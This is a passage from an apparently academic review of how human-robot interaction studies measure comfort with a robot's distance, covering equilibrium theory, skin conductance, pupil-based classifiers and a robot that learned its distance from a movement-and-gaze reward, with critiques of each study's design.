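Irfan and colleagues suggest using each method to check the other. This works well when the two agree, but when they conflict, a researcher needs further evidence. A bodily signal is the obvious candidate, provided that it covers the same moment as the report. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of robotic limbs working close to the body, shows how the signal and the report can differ in timing. It recorded skin conductance as a limb entered the space near a person but collected questionnaires after each session, and it treats the two as measures on different timescales.

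A better test of the hidden discomfort would have the robot pass behind people at times fixed in advance, and would include some dummy passes in which a loudspeaker played the motor noise while the robot stayed still. Coders would watch film with the robot and the handheld device masked, so that they could judge only from the person's body. Some participants would have no device, to show whether holding one changes how people behave, and the analysis would include everyone. Afterwards, each participant could choose between a quick second session with the robot passing behind them and a slower one in which it stayed in view. If the people who had signalled discomfort without showing it chose the slower session, the coders had probably missed real discomfort.

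## What the distance people keep does and does not show

A laser rangefinder can record how far a person stands from a robot without asking her to answer on a slider or having coders judge from film whether she looked tense. This makes distance an attractive measure, and researchers often read it as comfort.

People who stand closer to a robot are not necessarily more comfortable with it. In *Come Closer* (2023), people came within 0.99 metres of an introverted robot receptionist on average, but only within 1.36 metres of an extroverted one. They may have felt more comfortable with the introverted robot, or they may have come closer because a reserved robot is harder to understand. The difference appeared only among people who interacted with the robot, which fits either explanation. Using a kiosk beside the robot also affected where people stood.

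### Balancing distance against eye contact

The best-known reason for not interpreting distance on its own is equilibrium theory, which Argyle and Dean (1965) proposed in *Eye-Contact, Distance and Affiliation*. Two people in conversation are drawn towards each other but also want to avoid getting too close, and they settle at a level of intimacy that balances these tendencies. Distance, eye contact, body orientation, smiling and the topic all contribute to that level. If one person raises it in one of these ways, the other can lower it in another. Someone who feels stared at can step back, turn aside or change the subject. In a crowded lift, where nobody can step back, people look away instead.

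If this is right, a woman who stands a metre from a robot and looks at the floor may be no more at ease than one who stands a metre and a half away and meets its gaze. A robot that recorded only distance would rate the first woman more comfortable.

The evidence from people on gaze and distance is mixed. *Effect of Gaze on Personal Space* (Sicorello, Stevanov and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 experiment in which men made steadily more eye contact as the distance between them grew from 76 to 320 centimetres. Women's eye contact rose and then fell, perhaps because the distance became uncomfortable and they withdrew from the conversation. Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) found that people in virtual reality gave more space to computer-controlled figures that looked them in the eye.

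But some of the apparent trade-off may come from the way researchers counted eye contact. *Eye Contact and Distance* (Patterson, 1975) discusses the objection that when two people sit further apart, the observer often sits further from them too, and so may mistake looks near the eyes for eye contact. In *Eye contact, physical proximity and laughter* (1975), seven-year-olds who listened to something funny together made more eye contact when they sat closer, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They also laughed and smiled more. The children may have enjoyed the extra intimacy and not wanted to offset it.

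Sicorello and colleagues tested the theory directly. They asked 82 people to walk up to photographs of faces at eye height, as if to ask a stranger for directions. Some people saw faces looking straight at them, and others saw faces looking down by 10 degrees. People kept an average distance of 1.23 metres, and gaze made no difference. The data were about four times as likely under a model with no effect of gaze as under one with an effect. However, a photograph may be a weak test. In some earlier experiments, a direct gaze raised bodily arousal only when the face was live, and people may step back because of that arousal. The study was also too small to detect a weak effect.

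Unlike the person in a photograph, a robot is physically present, but people may not treat its gaze as they would a person's. In *Applicability of Equilibrium Theory of Intimacy to Non-Verbal Interaction with Robots* (2013), Kamide, Kawabe and colleagues looked for the trade-off by having a robot introduce itself to participants. They varied the robot's distance and how long it made eye contact, and measured how long each participant looked at it. People looked longer when the robot was farther away, as equilibrium theory predicts, though they may also have needed more time to make out a distant robot's face and gestures.

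### Disliking a robot that stares

Kamide and colleagues fixed the distance and let gaze vary. Mumm and Mutlu (2011) instead controlled gaze and measured how far people stayed from Wakamaru, a humanoid robot. They made the robot either likeable or dislikeable and had it either look at the participant or avert its gaze. Mead and Matarić's *Robots Have Needs Too* gives the average distances in that experiment as 1.0 to 1.1 metres.

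People who disliked the robot stood further away when it looked at them more, while people who liked it kept about the same distance either way. In its simplest form, equilibrium theory predicts that both groups would back away from the extra gaze. People who liked the robot may well have wanted more intimacy and so had no reason to offset it. But without a separate measure of how much intimacy each person wanted, this kind of explanation could make the theory fit almost any result.

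Mumm and Mutlu also measured how much people were willing to disclose to the robot, which they called psychological distance. People who disliked the robot disclosed less. This measure is useful because poor eyesight or an awkwardly placed table can change where someone stands but should not make her less willing to talk about her private life. If someone both keeps her distance and discloses little, dislike becomes a more likely explanation, although shyness could also explain both.

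The experiment also shows how using distance as a measure of success could mislead a designer. If people dislike a robot, they will come closer when it looks away, but they may dislike it just as much as before.

### Why some people stand closer

In *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) studied 30 people with and without robotics experience. The participants approached a robot, and it also approached them, either autonomously or by remote control, with its head pointed at their face or their legs. People who had experience with pets or robots kept less distance from the robot. They may have been less afraid, or better at predicting what it would do.

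In Takayama and Pantofaru's study, pointing the robot's head at people's faces increased the minimum comfortable distance for women and decreased it for men. An average over all participants could therefore show no effect of gaze even if most of them reacted to it. *Gender and Robots* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment in which eight women rated a robot worse when it looked at them more, and twelve men rated it better. These ratings match the pattern in the distances, so the women's extra distance may have reflected dislike. But the groups were small, and gender effects vary between studies.

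Takayama and Pantofaru asked people for distances at which they felt comfortable, so their results cannot reveal a gap between the distance people keep and the comfort they report. The question asked also seems to affect the distance a great deal. Mead and Matarić put the averages in that study at 0.25 to 0.52 metres. When they used the same model of robot, a PR2, but asked about distance in the context of a conversation, the average was 0.94 metres. The participants and procedures also differed, but people can easily feel comfortable with a robot at a distance they would find odd for talking to it.

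Takayama and Pantofaru also found that more agreeable people approached the robot more closely. Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020) found the opposite in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, in which forty people in Prague walked up to a 58-centimetre NAO robot on a platform that raised its head to nearly the height of theirs. They stopped 48 centimetres away on average, and more agreeable people stayed further back (r = 0.35). Lehmann and colleagues suggest that considerate people take more care not to intrude. People who found the robot more humanlike also kept further away (r = 0.55), as they might if they were giving it the room they would give a person.

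The evidence for courtesy is suggestive at best. The link with agreeableness (p = 0.028) would not remain significant after correcting for tests of all five personality traits, and people did not keep significantly further away when the robot responded to their approach by leaning back. The set-up also limited where they could stand. The platform's edge was about 40 centimetres from the robot, and a few people had to go close to read the instructions on its chest. Standing close could therefore reflect poor eyesight rather than boldness.

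Even so, each person was fairly consistent. Across three sessions, a person's distances typically varied by about 5 centimetres, compared with 11 centimetres between people. So distance can be a reliable measure even if researchers can't tell from it what they are measuring.

### Standing where the robot can understand

Mead and Matarić studied a more practical reason for choosing a distance. In their earlier tests, speech recognition worked adequately within 2.5 metres, and face and hand-gesture recognition did so between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. A robot that needs both therefore works best at 1.5 to 2.5 metres, which is at or beyond the far end of the distances people usually find comfortable. Newer sensors may well have a wider range, but any robot that relies on microphones and cameras will work better from some positions than others.

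The experiment tested whether people would move to suit the robot. In a version of the stop-distance method, one hundred people halted a humanoid robot where they thought it was ideally placed for a face-to-face conversation, both as it approached and as it backed away from close up. The average distance was 1.14 metres. Each person then told the robot 50 times which of four boxes to look at, five times at each of ten distances from 0.25 to 4.75 metres. The robot looked at the right box if it "understood" and shook its head if it did not.

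The researchers controlled the robot's failures so that it understood 20 of each participant's 50 instructions. For 20 people, the successes were spread evenly over the ten distances. For the other 80, they clustered around one randomly assigned distance, where the robot understood every instruction. Afterwards, all the participants chose their ideal conversation distance again and then said where they thought the robot had performed best.

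On average, people's preferred distance shifted about 54% of the way to the distance where the robot actually understood them best, and 93% of the way to the distance where they believed it did. The second figure is less convincing, because people gave their preference and their belief one after the other by the same procedure and may have repeated themselves. But the random assignment makes the first figure good evidence that the robot's performance changed where people wanted it to stand.

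They fell short of the actual best distance partly because they misjudged it. Mead and Matarić fitted this curve:

p = 1.32 x^0.51

Here x is the robot's actual best distance in metres and p is where people thought it was. If the robot worked best at 4.25 metres, people placed that point at about 2.8 metres on average. Mead and Matarić describe this as underestimation, but people underestimate only when the best distance is beyond about 1.8 metres. At shorter distances, the curve shows them overestimating, so a best distance of 0.75 metres becomes about 1.1 metres.

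The task itself also seems to have shifted people's preferences. Among the 20 people for whom distance made no difference to the robot's performance, the average preferred distance still rose from 1.12 to 1.39 metres. Mead and Matarić subtracted this 27-centimetre shift before calculating the percentages above. They do not identify its cause, but people may have come to regard a larger gap as normal after seeing the robot work from nearly five metres away.

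For *A Large-Scale Study of Proxemics and Gaze in Groups*, Miller, DeVeaux and colleagues followed 232 students through eight weekly sessions in virtual reality. For a typical pair, the closest distance, ignoring the nearest five seconds, grew from 1.44 to 2.31 metres. The students may have moved apart for practical reasons rather than because they felt less at ease with one another. For most of the time their voices did not fade with distance, so they did not need to stay close to be heard, and they often needed space for the three-dimensional models they were building.

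The students also had one another in view slightly more often as the weeks went on. This is consistent with equilibrium theory, but it may only reflect that a person who stands further back can see more of the group without meaning to look at anyone. In a separate analysis of single moments, pairs who faced each other were about 20 centimetres further apart than pairs who faced the same way. This fits the theory better, though the gap could also arise because people stand side by side to look at the same object.

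### Three reasons for the same 1.2 metres

Suppose three visitors each stop 1.2 metres from the robot in the hospital corridor. The first dislikes how it stares at her. The second is comfortable but gives it room to work, as she would a nurse. The third would stand closer, but the robot misheard her when she tried. If each reason is equally likely to produce that distance, measuring it gives no evidence of which one applies.

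A robot that learned to stay 1.2 metres from everyone would match the distances recorded for all three visitors. But it would keep staring at the first visitor, and the third would want it closer once someone fixed its microphone. To find out why each visitor keeps that distance, a researcher has to change one thing at a time, such as the robot's gaze or its microphone, and see which visitors move.

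| Reason for the distance | What to change | What should happen | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | the robot looks away | she comes closer | how much she likes the robot and discloses to it |
| Courtesy | she learns that the robot needs no room | she comes closer | how considerate she thinks she has to be towards it |
| Wish to be heard | the robot hears better close up | she comes closer | what it understood at each distance, and where she thinks it hears best |

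The researcher should also record where the visitor and the robot are looking and how they are standing, since either can offset a change in distance. Furniture, eyesight and hearing matter too. The robot should sometimes set the distance, with the visitor reporting her comfort each time, to show whether any distance under 1.2 metres bothers her.

The reasons can also combine. For example, a visitor who dislikes the robot may still want it to hear her. Courtesy is probably the hardest to separate from discomfort, because someone who gives a robot room out of politeness may also be too polite to say she minds when it comes closer.

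## Skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size as signs of discomfort

A visitor who is too polite to say that a robot came too close may still have sweaty palms. Physiological signals also change within seconds, and researchers can record them without interrupting the encounter. But skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size respond to many things besides discomfort.

### Arousal and discomfort

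Researchers measure skin conductance by passing a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. Sweat makes the skin conduct better, and the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls the sweat glands. In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, Gupta, Shin and colleagues distinguish the slow drift of this signal from its brief peaks, which follow arousing events.

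The heart also responds to the parasympathetic system, which calms the body. Researchers often measure heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which tends to fall under acute stress. Someya, Tobe and colleagues point out in *Human-Robot Personal Space Evaluated with Biological Information Emotion Estimation Method* that heart rate also changes with breathing and exercise, so it is hard to interpret in someone who is walking.

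Pupils shrink in bright light and widen with mental effort. *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal* describes an early experiment in which people's pupils widened as they had to remember more digits. A difficult question in a conversation with a robot could also widen a person's pupils.

All three signals also reflect arousal of any kind. People who are afraid of an approaching robot, fascinated by it or startled by its motor may all show the same peak in skin conductance. Discomfort is narrower than arousal because it has to be unpleasant.

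Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern, as *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* recounts. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this idea the "fingerprints hypothesis". Even if fear has such a pattern, two electrodes on one hand would record only part of it.

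A recent experiment shows that pupil size alone is a poor indicator of whether a feeling is pleasant. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional valence through pupil*, showed 40 students 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant pictures, all equally bright. Classifiers that used only the pupil recordings distinguished the two kinds with about 57% accuracy, which is near chance. Accuracy rose to about 79% among pictures that were only mildly arousing and had a similar amount of fine detail, but that figure is based on at most seven pictures. Pupil size is probably even harder to interpret in robot studies, because a robot driving across a room changes the light, the detail and the arousal at once.

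Researchers can easily mistake arousal for stress. Gupta and colleagues recorded skin conductance and heartbeats from 17 people sitting in a flat while one or two robot dogs walked around. The signals indicated more arousal with the robots present than while people watched a nature video, and Gupta and colleagues interpret this as stress. It may have been, but delight at seeing a robot dog would also raise arousal.

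Someya and colleagues tried to solve this problem by adding brain waves, which they used to estimate arousal. They estimated pleasantness from heart rate variability and combined the two estimates to assign each moment to one of eight emotions. When a robot entered one participant's personal space at 0.2 metres per second, the scores for "tense" and "unpleasant" rose. At 0.4 metres per second, the same person's "sleepy" score rose slightly. A faster approach is unlikely to make someone sleepier, so the emotion labels need to be checked against something else.

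### Skin conductance and preferred distance

In *The physiological correlates of interpersonal space*, Candini, Battaglia and colleagues (2021) examined whether people whose skin responds more strongly to a nearby stranger also want more room. Twenty-three people stood against a wall with their eyes closed while a woman they did not know moved to a spot between 25 and 105 centimetres away. At a tone, they opened their eyes and held her gaze for five seconds. In some runs she was a step closer each time they looked, and in others a step further away.

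Skin conductance rose as she got closer, mainly in the runs where she was approaching. The same people later took a stop-distance test without electrodes, and those whose skin conductance had risen more steeply preferred a larger distance (p = 0.035). This agreement is encouraging, but the steepness of the rise accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in preferred distance, and with only 23 people the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7.

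At the two closest positions, skin conductance was clearly higher when the woman was approaching than when she was withdrawing, but people chose almost the same distance in both cases (51.3 and 52.4 centimetres). Novelty cannot explain the difference in skin conductance, because in the withdrawing runs the closest positions came first, when she was most novel. Candini and colleagues suggest that people anticipated her next move and perhaps expected her to touch them. If so, both measures could be accurate, because skin conductance reflected what might happen next while the stop-distance recorded where people wanted her to be.

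Candini and colleagues did not ask for comfort ratings while recording skin conductance, so their experiment cannot show whether people felt uncomfortable when it rose. They acknowledge that a stranger's closeness can be arousing whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

In *Physiological Response to Facial Expressions in Peripersonal Space Determines Interpersonal Distance*, Cartaud, Ruggiero and colleagues (2018) showed 37 people three-dimensional figures made of moving dots, each with a photograph of an angry, happy or neutral face. People rated the angry and happy figures as almost equally arousing (2.23 and 2.01), but wanted the angry ones to pass about 10 centimetres further away. So how arousing a figure felt did not fully explain how much room people wanted.

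Cartaud and colleagues found that skin conductance was higher for angry figures at 65 centimetres than at 2.5 metres, but not for happy or neutral ones. Higher skin conductance also predicted a larger preferred passing distance, by about 5 centimetres for each extra 0.01 microsiemens. However, they calculated this from only the angry and neutral figures, because those two produced different skin responses. Happy figures would have been the best test of whether skin conductance reflects discomfort or arousal in general, since people found them arousing but did not mind them coming closer.

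### Approaching robots and virtual figures

Rubagotti and colleagues found no recordings of these signals around a plain mobile robot, but *Investigation of impressions for approach motion of a mobile robot* (Hanajima, Ohta and colleagues, 2005) is an early exception. Seven men each sat on a floor cushion while a small wheeled robot turned from side to side about two metres away. After half a minute, the robot drove towards him and turned aside at around 55 centimetres. Each man experienced both a slow and a fast approach.

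Skin conductance peaks were larger while the robot approached than while it turned at a distance. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.06), and the approach always came after the turning, so the order may have affected the result. The speed of the approach made no significant difference, so the findings are weak support for the rule the researchers wanted to test, that robots should slow down near people.

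The men also rated each run on five scales. These fell into two groups, one about feeling relaxed, pleasant and secure, and the other mostly about how slow the robot seemed. Skin conductance during the approach was almost unrelated to the first group (r = −0.11) and more closely related to the second (r = 0.53). Hanajima and colleagues conclude that the signal reflected the men's observations of the robot's motion and not their peace of mind. But 14 runs from seven men are too few to rule out a moderate link with feeling relaxed. All seven worked in mechanical engineering and were used to robots, so they may have watched this one with interest and little fear.

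Both of these experiments used the same distances for everyone, although 60 centimetres may be intrusive for one person and comfortable for another. *Differential Physiological Responses to Proxemic and Facial Threats in Virtual Avatar Interactions* (Nierula, Lafci and colleagues, 2025) measured each person's boundary first. Sixteen people in virtual reality took a stop-distance test, halting an approaching figure at 1.47 metres on average. In the main trials, the figure walked up with a neutral or angry face and stood still for five seconds, either outside the participant's own boundary or at 28–34% of that distance, which is 41 to 50 centimetres for the average participant.

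| What changed | Discomfort rating | Skin conductance | Heart rate variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure stood inside the boundary | rose | rose | no significant change |
| The figure looked angry | rose | no significant change | fell |

Ratings and skin conductance therefore agreed about the intrusion but disagreed about the angry face. Monitoring only skin conductance would have missed a source of discomfort that participants reported. The missing effects may partly reflect the small sample, since the skin analysis used 12 people and the heart analysis 14. Nierula and colleagues also calculated heart rate variability from five-second stretches, half the recommended minimum, although they averaged over 15 trials.

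The intrusion raised skin conductance while the figure stood still, but not while it walked up. Nierula and colleagues conclude that prolonged closeness is more arousing than the approach. But a skin response takes a second or more to develop, and the figure, walking at 1.2 metres per second, got from the average boundary to its final position in less than a second. A reaction to its crossing the boundary would therefore have appeared mostly after it stopped.

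The skin conductance analysis excluded four of the 16 participants because they showed no skin response in at least one condition. A robot that relied on this signal might never detect such people's discomfort.

### Estimating comfort from the eyes

Eye-tracking glasses record pupil size and gaze direction together, without electrodes. Watanabe, Förster and Ishimaru (2025), in *SensPS*, had ten students wear them along with a sensor wristband. Each student sat and talked with another person for two minutes at 2 metres, then at 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres, and rated each distance. The best of eight classifiers predicted the ratings with an F1 score of 0.87. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Gaze and pupil size were the most useful measurements, and the wristband added little.

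Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have succeeded by detecting how far away the other person was, which could be measured directly. Pupils are smaller when people look at something close, and participants marked the closest distance as uncomfortable.

In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with a robot. Nineteen people sat on a high chair and chatted with Ameca, a humanoid 1.87 metres tall with a silicone face. A language model generated what Ameca said. They talked for three minutes at each distance while the experimenter was out of the room.

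| Order | Distance | Mean comfort (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 m | 8.32 |
| Second | 1.5 m | 7.71 |
| Third | 1.0 m | 7.74 |
| Fourth | 0.5 m | 7.64 |

The ratings differed significantly overall (p = 0.029), though no two distances had significantly different ratings after correction for multiple comparisons. But the distances always came in this order, so we cannot separate the effect of closeness from the effect of time. Nearly all of the fall came between the first and second conversations, and moving another metre closer made almost no difference. People may have enjoyed their first few minutes with a humanoid robot most. Or they may have been getting used to it, which would have hidden a growing dislike of its closeness. In Nierula's experiment, both the discomfort ratings and the preferred distance fell during a single session. Varying the order between participants would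 have largely solved the problem.

The ratings also depended much more on the person than on the distance. The published averages, standard deviations and test result imply that about 87% of the variation was between participants and only about 2% between distances. A classifier trained on these ratings mostly has to distinguish people who give high scores from people who give low ones, but a robot needs to detect when the person in front of it becomes less comfortable.

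### How good was the classifier?

Kushina and colleagues counted ratings of 8 and above as comfortable and trained eight models to predict from the eye recordings whether a rating was comfortable. They tested each model on a person it had not been trained on. The best model was a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. It had an accuracy of 0.671 and an F1 score of 0.73.

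These figures look less impressive when converted to numbers of recordings. The published fractions for all eight models are consistent with 76 recordings, 49 in one category and 27 in the other. If those counts are right, the tree correctly classified 34 of the 49 and 17 of the 27. The table compares the tree with a program that always picks the larger category.

| | Decision tree | Always the larger category |
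|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 76 | 51 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.645 |
| F1 for the larger category | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Average success rate over the two categories | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The tree gets only two more recordings right than the program that ignores the eyes and always gives the same answer, and its F1 score is lower. It compares better on the measure in the last row, because the other program gets one category entirely wrong. The tree may therefore have found a real pattern, but some of its advantage is probably luck, since it was the best of eight models. By the same reconstruction, the other seven scored between 0.43 and 0.56 on the last row's measure, about what guessing would achieve.

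The reconstruction fits Kushina and colleagues' description of their confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong predictions, in which the tree predicted comfort better than discomfort. "Comfortable" would then be the larger category, with 69% correct against 63% for "not comfortable". But in their methods section they call "not comfortable" the majority, and they mention excluding three recordings, which should have left 73. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison if the 49–27 split is right, but only the original counts could confirm that split.

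The most important eye measurement also changed between the two studies, from the skewness of the gaze point (how lopsided the spread of a person's gaze was) with a human partner to the minimum pupil diameter with Ameca. Watanabe and colleagues associate small pupils with closeness, and so with discomfort, whereas Kushina and colleagues associate them with rest and relaxation. Both interpretations are plausible, but they would lead a robot to opposite conclusions about whether a person is comfortable.

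The studies also defined comfort differently. Watanabe and colleagues counted only a perfect 10 as comfortable, so a rating of 9 meant discomfort in their study and comfort in the one with Ameca. Kushina and colleagues lowered the threshold because they expected lower scores with the robot. Under the earlier threshold, none of their recordings at half a metre would have counted as comfortable, because the highest rating at that distance was 9.83. The two F1 scores are therefore weak evidence of whether comfort is easier to detect from people's eyes when they are with humans or with robots.

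### Checking reports against a signal trained on them

Suppose a participant wants Ameca to back away, and her pupil size reflects this, but she rates it a 9 to be polite. If the classifier labels her "not comfortable", the researchers count this as an error, because her rating is the standard. In the reconstruction, the tree's labels differed from the ratings on 25 recordings. In any of these, either the label or the rating could be wrong, and the researchers cannot tell which from the study.

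Training the model on self-reports and then scoring it against self-reports cannot show whether the reports are right. Even a perfect score would show only that eye measurements can predict what people report. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes a similar problem in emotion research. Scientists choose categories such as anger and fear, train a classifier to recognise them, then treat its success as evidence that each category has a bodily or neural signature. The same limit applies when engineers use stated preferences to tune a robot's reward weights, which set how much each observation counts towards its score.

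If a model of this kind reproduced people's ratings accurately, a robot could still use it to estimate their comfort continuously without asking. The model's estimates could not, however, be grounds for rejecting what people report.

To test whether pupil size reveals discomfort that ratings miss, researchers need an outcome that comes from neither the questionnaire nor the eye tracker. For example, they could let participants end the last conversation whenever they liked, and later invite them back to talk to the robot at the same distance for the same payment. They would then compare people who had given the same rating. The pupil signal would add something to the ratings only if those with a stronger signal left sooner and came back less often.

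Leaving early could also mean that someone was bored or busy, so the researchers would need to vary the distance at random and check whether the pattern was stronger when the robot was closer. They should also compare each person's pupil size with that person's baseline under the same light. Finally, they should include an exciting but welcome event, such as the robot announcing from half a metre away that the participant has won a prize, because a signal that rises just as much then is measuring arousal rather than discomfort.

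## A robot that learned distance from body movement and gaze

A robot that has to adjust its distance during an encounter needs a score for the person's discomfort that it can calculate immediately. Questionnaires would interrupt the encounter, and few people will wear electrodes to talk to a robot. In *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction* (2008), Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues based the score on how people shift their position and look away, which they do without much thought. They point out that when two people interact, both automatically adjust distance and eye contact to avoid discomfort, and they wanted a robot to adjust too.

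The humanoid robot Robovie II spent 30 minutes with each participant, adjusting six settings without the person having to tell it what they liked. Three settings were the distances it kept during intimate, personal and social interactions, based on Hall's zones. The others were how much of the time it met the person's gaze, how long it waited between speaking and gesturing, and how fast it gestured.

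### The reward

A reward function is the formula that turns what a learning system observes into the score it tries to raise. This robot's was short:

R = −0.2m + 500g

Here m is how far the person moved, in millimetres, and g is the share of the time she spent looking at the robot, from 0 to 1. The reward rises by 50 for every ten percentage points of looking and falls by 50 for every 25 centimetres of movement. Equilibrium theory gives some support for both terms, since someone who feels crowded can step back or look elsewhere. The table shows the reward for three invented episodes.

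| What the person does | Movement | Time spent looking | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts about and often looks away | 300 mm | 60% | −60 + 300 = 240 |
| Stands still and mostly watches the robot | 0 mm | 90% | 0 + 450 = 450 |
| Stands still and stares throughout at a robot that alarms her | 0 mm | 100% | 0 + 500 = 500 |

The formula correctly scores a calm, attentive person above a restless one. But it also gives its maximum score to someone too alarmed to look away from the robot, because it has no term that separates alarmed staring from interest. Something close to this happened in the experiment, when Participant 3 found the robot's gestures too fast and fixed her gaze on them.

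People can also look longer at a robot just to see it clearly. This may be why people in Kamide's experiment looked longer at a robot that stood farther away. With this reward, a robot would back away from such people even if they were already comfortable with its distance.

Mitsunaga and colleagues used people's stated preferences to tune the reward weights, 0.2 and 500. A high reward therefore cannot prove those preferences wrong, and neither could the eye-tracking classifier.

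### How the robot changed its settings

The robot had no formula for how its settings would affect the person, so it had to find out by trying small changes. The method, policy gradient reinforcement learning, estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the settings so that the reward rises fastest. It works in rounds:

1. The robot makes ten variations of its current settings. In each one, it randomly raises, lowers or keeps each of the six settings, always by the same small amount for a given setting.
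2. It interacts with the person using each variation and records the reward.
3. For each setting, it sorts the ten rewards into three groups (raised, lowered and unchanged) and averages each group.
4. If the unchanged group has the highest average, it leaves that setting alone. Otherwise it subtracts the "lowered" average from the "raised" one, which shows which way to go and how strongly.
5. It scales the six results so that they add up to a step of fixed length, changes all the settings together, and starts the next round from there.

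Suppose the personal distance is currently 80 centimetres and the robot varies it by 15. These rewards are invented:

| Distance tried | Rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 65 cm | 290, 310, 330 | 310 |
| 80 cm | 300, 330, 350, 380 | 340 |
| 95 cm | 360, 400, 410 | 390 |

The difference between the outer averages is 390 − 310 = 80, so the robot moves further away. It then regroups the same ten rewards by each of the other settings, such as gesture speed and waiting time. Reusing the rewards keeps the number of trials low, whereas trying every combination of three values for six settings would take 729 variations, too many for a person to sit through.

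The averages are noisy because each contains only about three rewards and the other five settings were changing at the same time. If a participant takes a half-metre step for some unrelated reason, that reward falls by 100 points and the average of three falls by 33. More generally, if her rewards typically vary by about 50 points for reasons unrelated to distance, the difference between two averages of three will vary by about 40. The 80 points in the example could then reflect a real preference or a moderately unlucky round. The robot also changes its settings by the same overall amount whether the evidence is weak or strong. The errors should partly cancel out over many rounds, but half an hour limits the number of rounds.

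More data would not have helped with participant 3. Suppose she stood still for both slow and fast gestures, but looked at the slow ones 80% of the time and the fast ones 100%. The slow gestures would earn 400 points and the fast ones 500, so the robot would speed up. A noisy signal makes a robot wander around the right setting, but a signal with the wrong sign moves it steadily away, so learning better would make the outcome worse for her.

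### What happened with 12 people

The researchers compared the robot's final settings with the distances participants said they preferred and would accept. Of the 36 distances, 25 ended in the acceptable range: the intimate distance for 8 of the 12 participants, the personal distance for 7 and the social distance for 10.

An acceptable range can be wide, so a robot that never learned anything might also end up inside it. A better test is whether the robot's settings got closer to each person's stated preferences than they were at the start. Overall, the gap did not shrink significantly, though with only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The abstract claims that the method "enables autonomous adaptation to individual preferences", but these results support the weaker claim that the robot adapted and often ended up at distances people could accept.

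The 12 don't include three participants whom Mitsunaga and colleagues excluded for neither moving nor looking away. If we count those three as failures, the robot reached an acceptable distance for 8, 7 and 10 people out of 15, or 53%, 47% and 67%. That may be too harsh, since the robot could have been at an acceptable distance from some of them by chance. But anyone who wanted to use such a robot in a hospital would need the figure for all visitors, including those who stand still.

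All three said aloud that they were uncomfortable. A robot that understood speech could have backed off at once, but this one relied on tiny bodily signals, and its score stayed roughly the same whatever it did. If all ten rewards in a round are 500, every average is 500 and the differences between them are zero, so the robot can't tell which way to adjust its behaviour. In practice, small measurement errors would make the rewards slightly unequal, and because the step length is fixed, those errors would cause real changes in distance.

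### Why people stand still

One possible reason is freezing, a defensive response in which a threatened animal or person moves less, the heart slows and the muscles tense. *Freezing in response to social threat* (Noordewier, Scheepers and Hilbert, 2019) describes a 2010 experiment by Roelofs, Hagenaars and Stins in which people standing on a pressure-sensitive platform swayed less while looking at angry faces than at happy or neutral ones. If an approaching robot can have the same effect, a person who stands still with a fixed gaze may be afraid, and the robot would still receive the highest reward under Mitsunaga's method.

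The evidence for freezing in social situations is not strong, though. Noordewier and colleagues repeated the heart-rate part of the experiment with 54 students. The students' hearts beat 92.2 times a minute during the angry faces, 93.5 during the neutral ones and 93.3 during the happy ones, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The drop from the resting rate of 94.2 was significant (p = 0.008), but it had worn off by the last 15 seconds of the minute. *Freeze-like responses to pain in humans and its modulation by social context* found no reduction in body sway in people who were expecting pain.

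Lange and Hagenaars (2025), in *I'm Still Standing*, studied a situation closer to the robot's. A stranger approached 87 students in steps of 20 centimetres while a platform recorded how they leaned and swayed. The analysis covered distances from 3 metres down to 40 centimetres. The students later reported an average preferred distance of 73 centimetres, so the stranger had come well inside it. Closeness had no general effect on leaning or swaying, so a robot that judged comfort by movement would have had no cue to stop.

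These students had unusually good reasons to stay where they were, because the researchers had warned them that the stranger would come very close, asked them to remain on the platform, and told them to keep looking at the stranger's face. But participants in robot experiments may also stand still and pay attention without instructions, if they think the researchers want them to.

Unease also affected different people's movement in different ways. Students with more social anxiety swayed more at several distances between 2.6 and 1.2 metres, the opposite of what Lange and Hagenaars had predicted. Students who felt tense at the start of the session swayed less during it (r = −0.22, p = 0.049). Neither effect is large, but they point in different directions. Mitsunaga's reward subtracts 0.2 points per millimetre of movement for everyone, and that single weight will not suit everyone if some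 people fidget when uneasy and others go still.

Outside studies of distance, people also often feel that something is wrong without showing it. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 40 people talking to a robot about recipes. At scripted moments, the robot interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or said too much or too little. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether the robot had made a mistake. The researchers then tested whether a neural network could detect the mistakes from silent video of people's faces. The best version had an AUC of 0.48. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen mistake than to a randomly chosen normal exchange, so 0.5 is guessing. The same design scored 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused, which suggests that the network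 was not the main problem.

Human observers did no better. Seventeen people watched 20 of the silent clips, six of which contained a mistake, and classified 56% correctly on average. Answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%, which was also the best individual score. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without expressing it. They add that the button may have contributed, since people who could press it to report a mistake had less need to react visibly. How often people hide their reactions in ordinary conversation is therefore uncertain. Still, the result makes it less surprising that three of the 15 people in Mitsunaga's experiment voiced discomfort without moving or looking away, and a better camera might not have helped.

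### Participants 5 and 7

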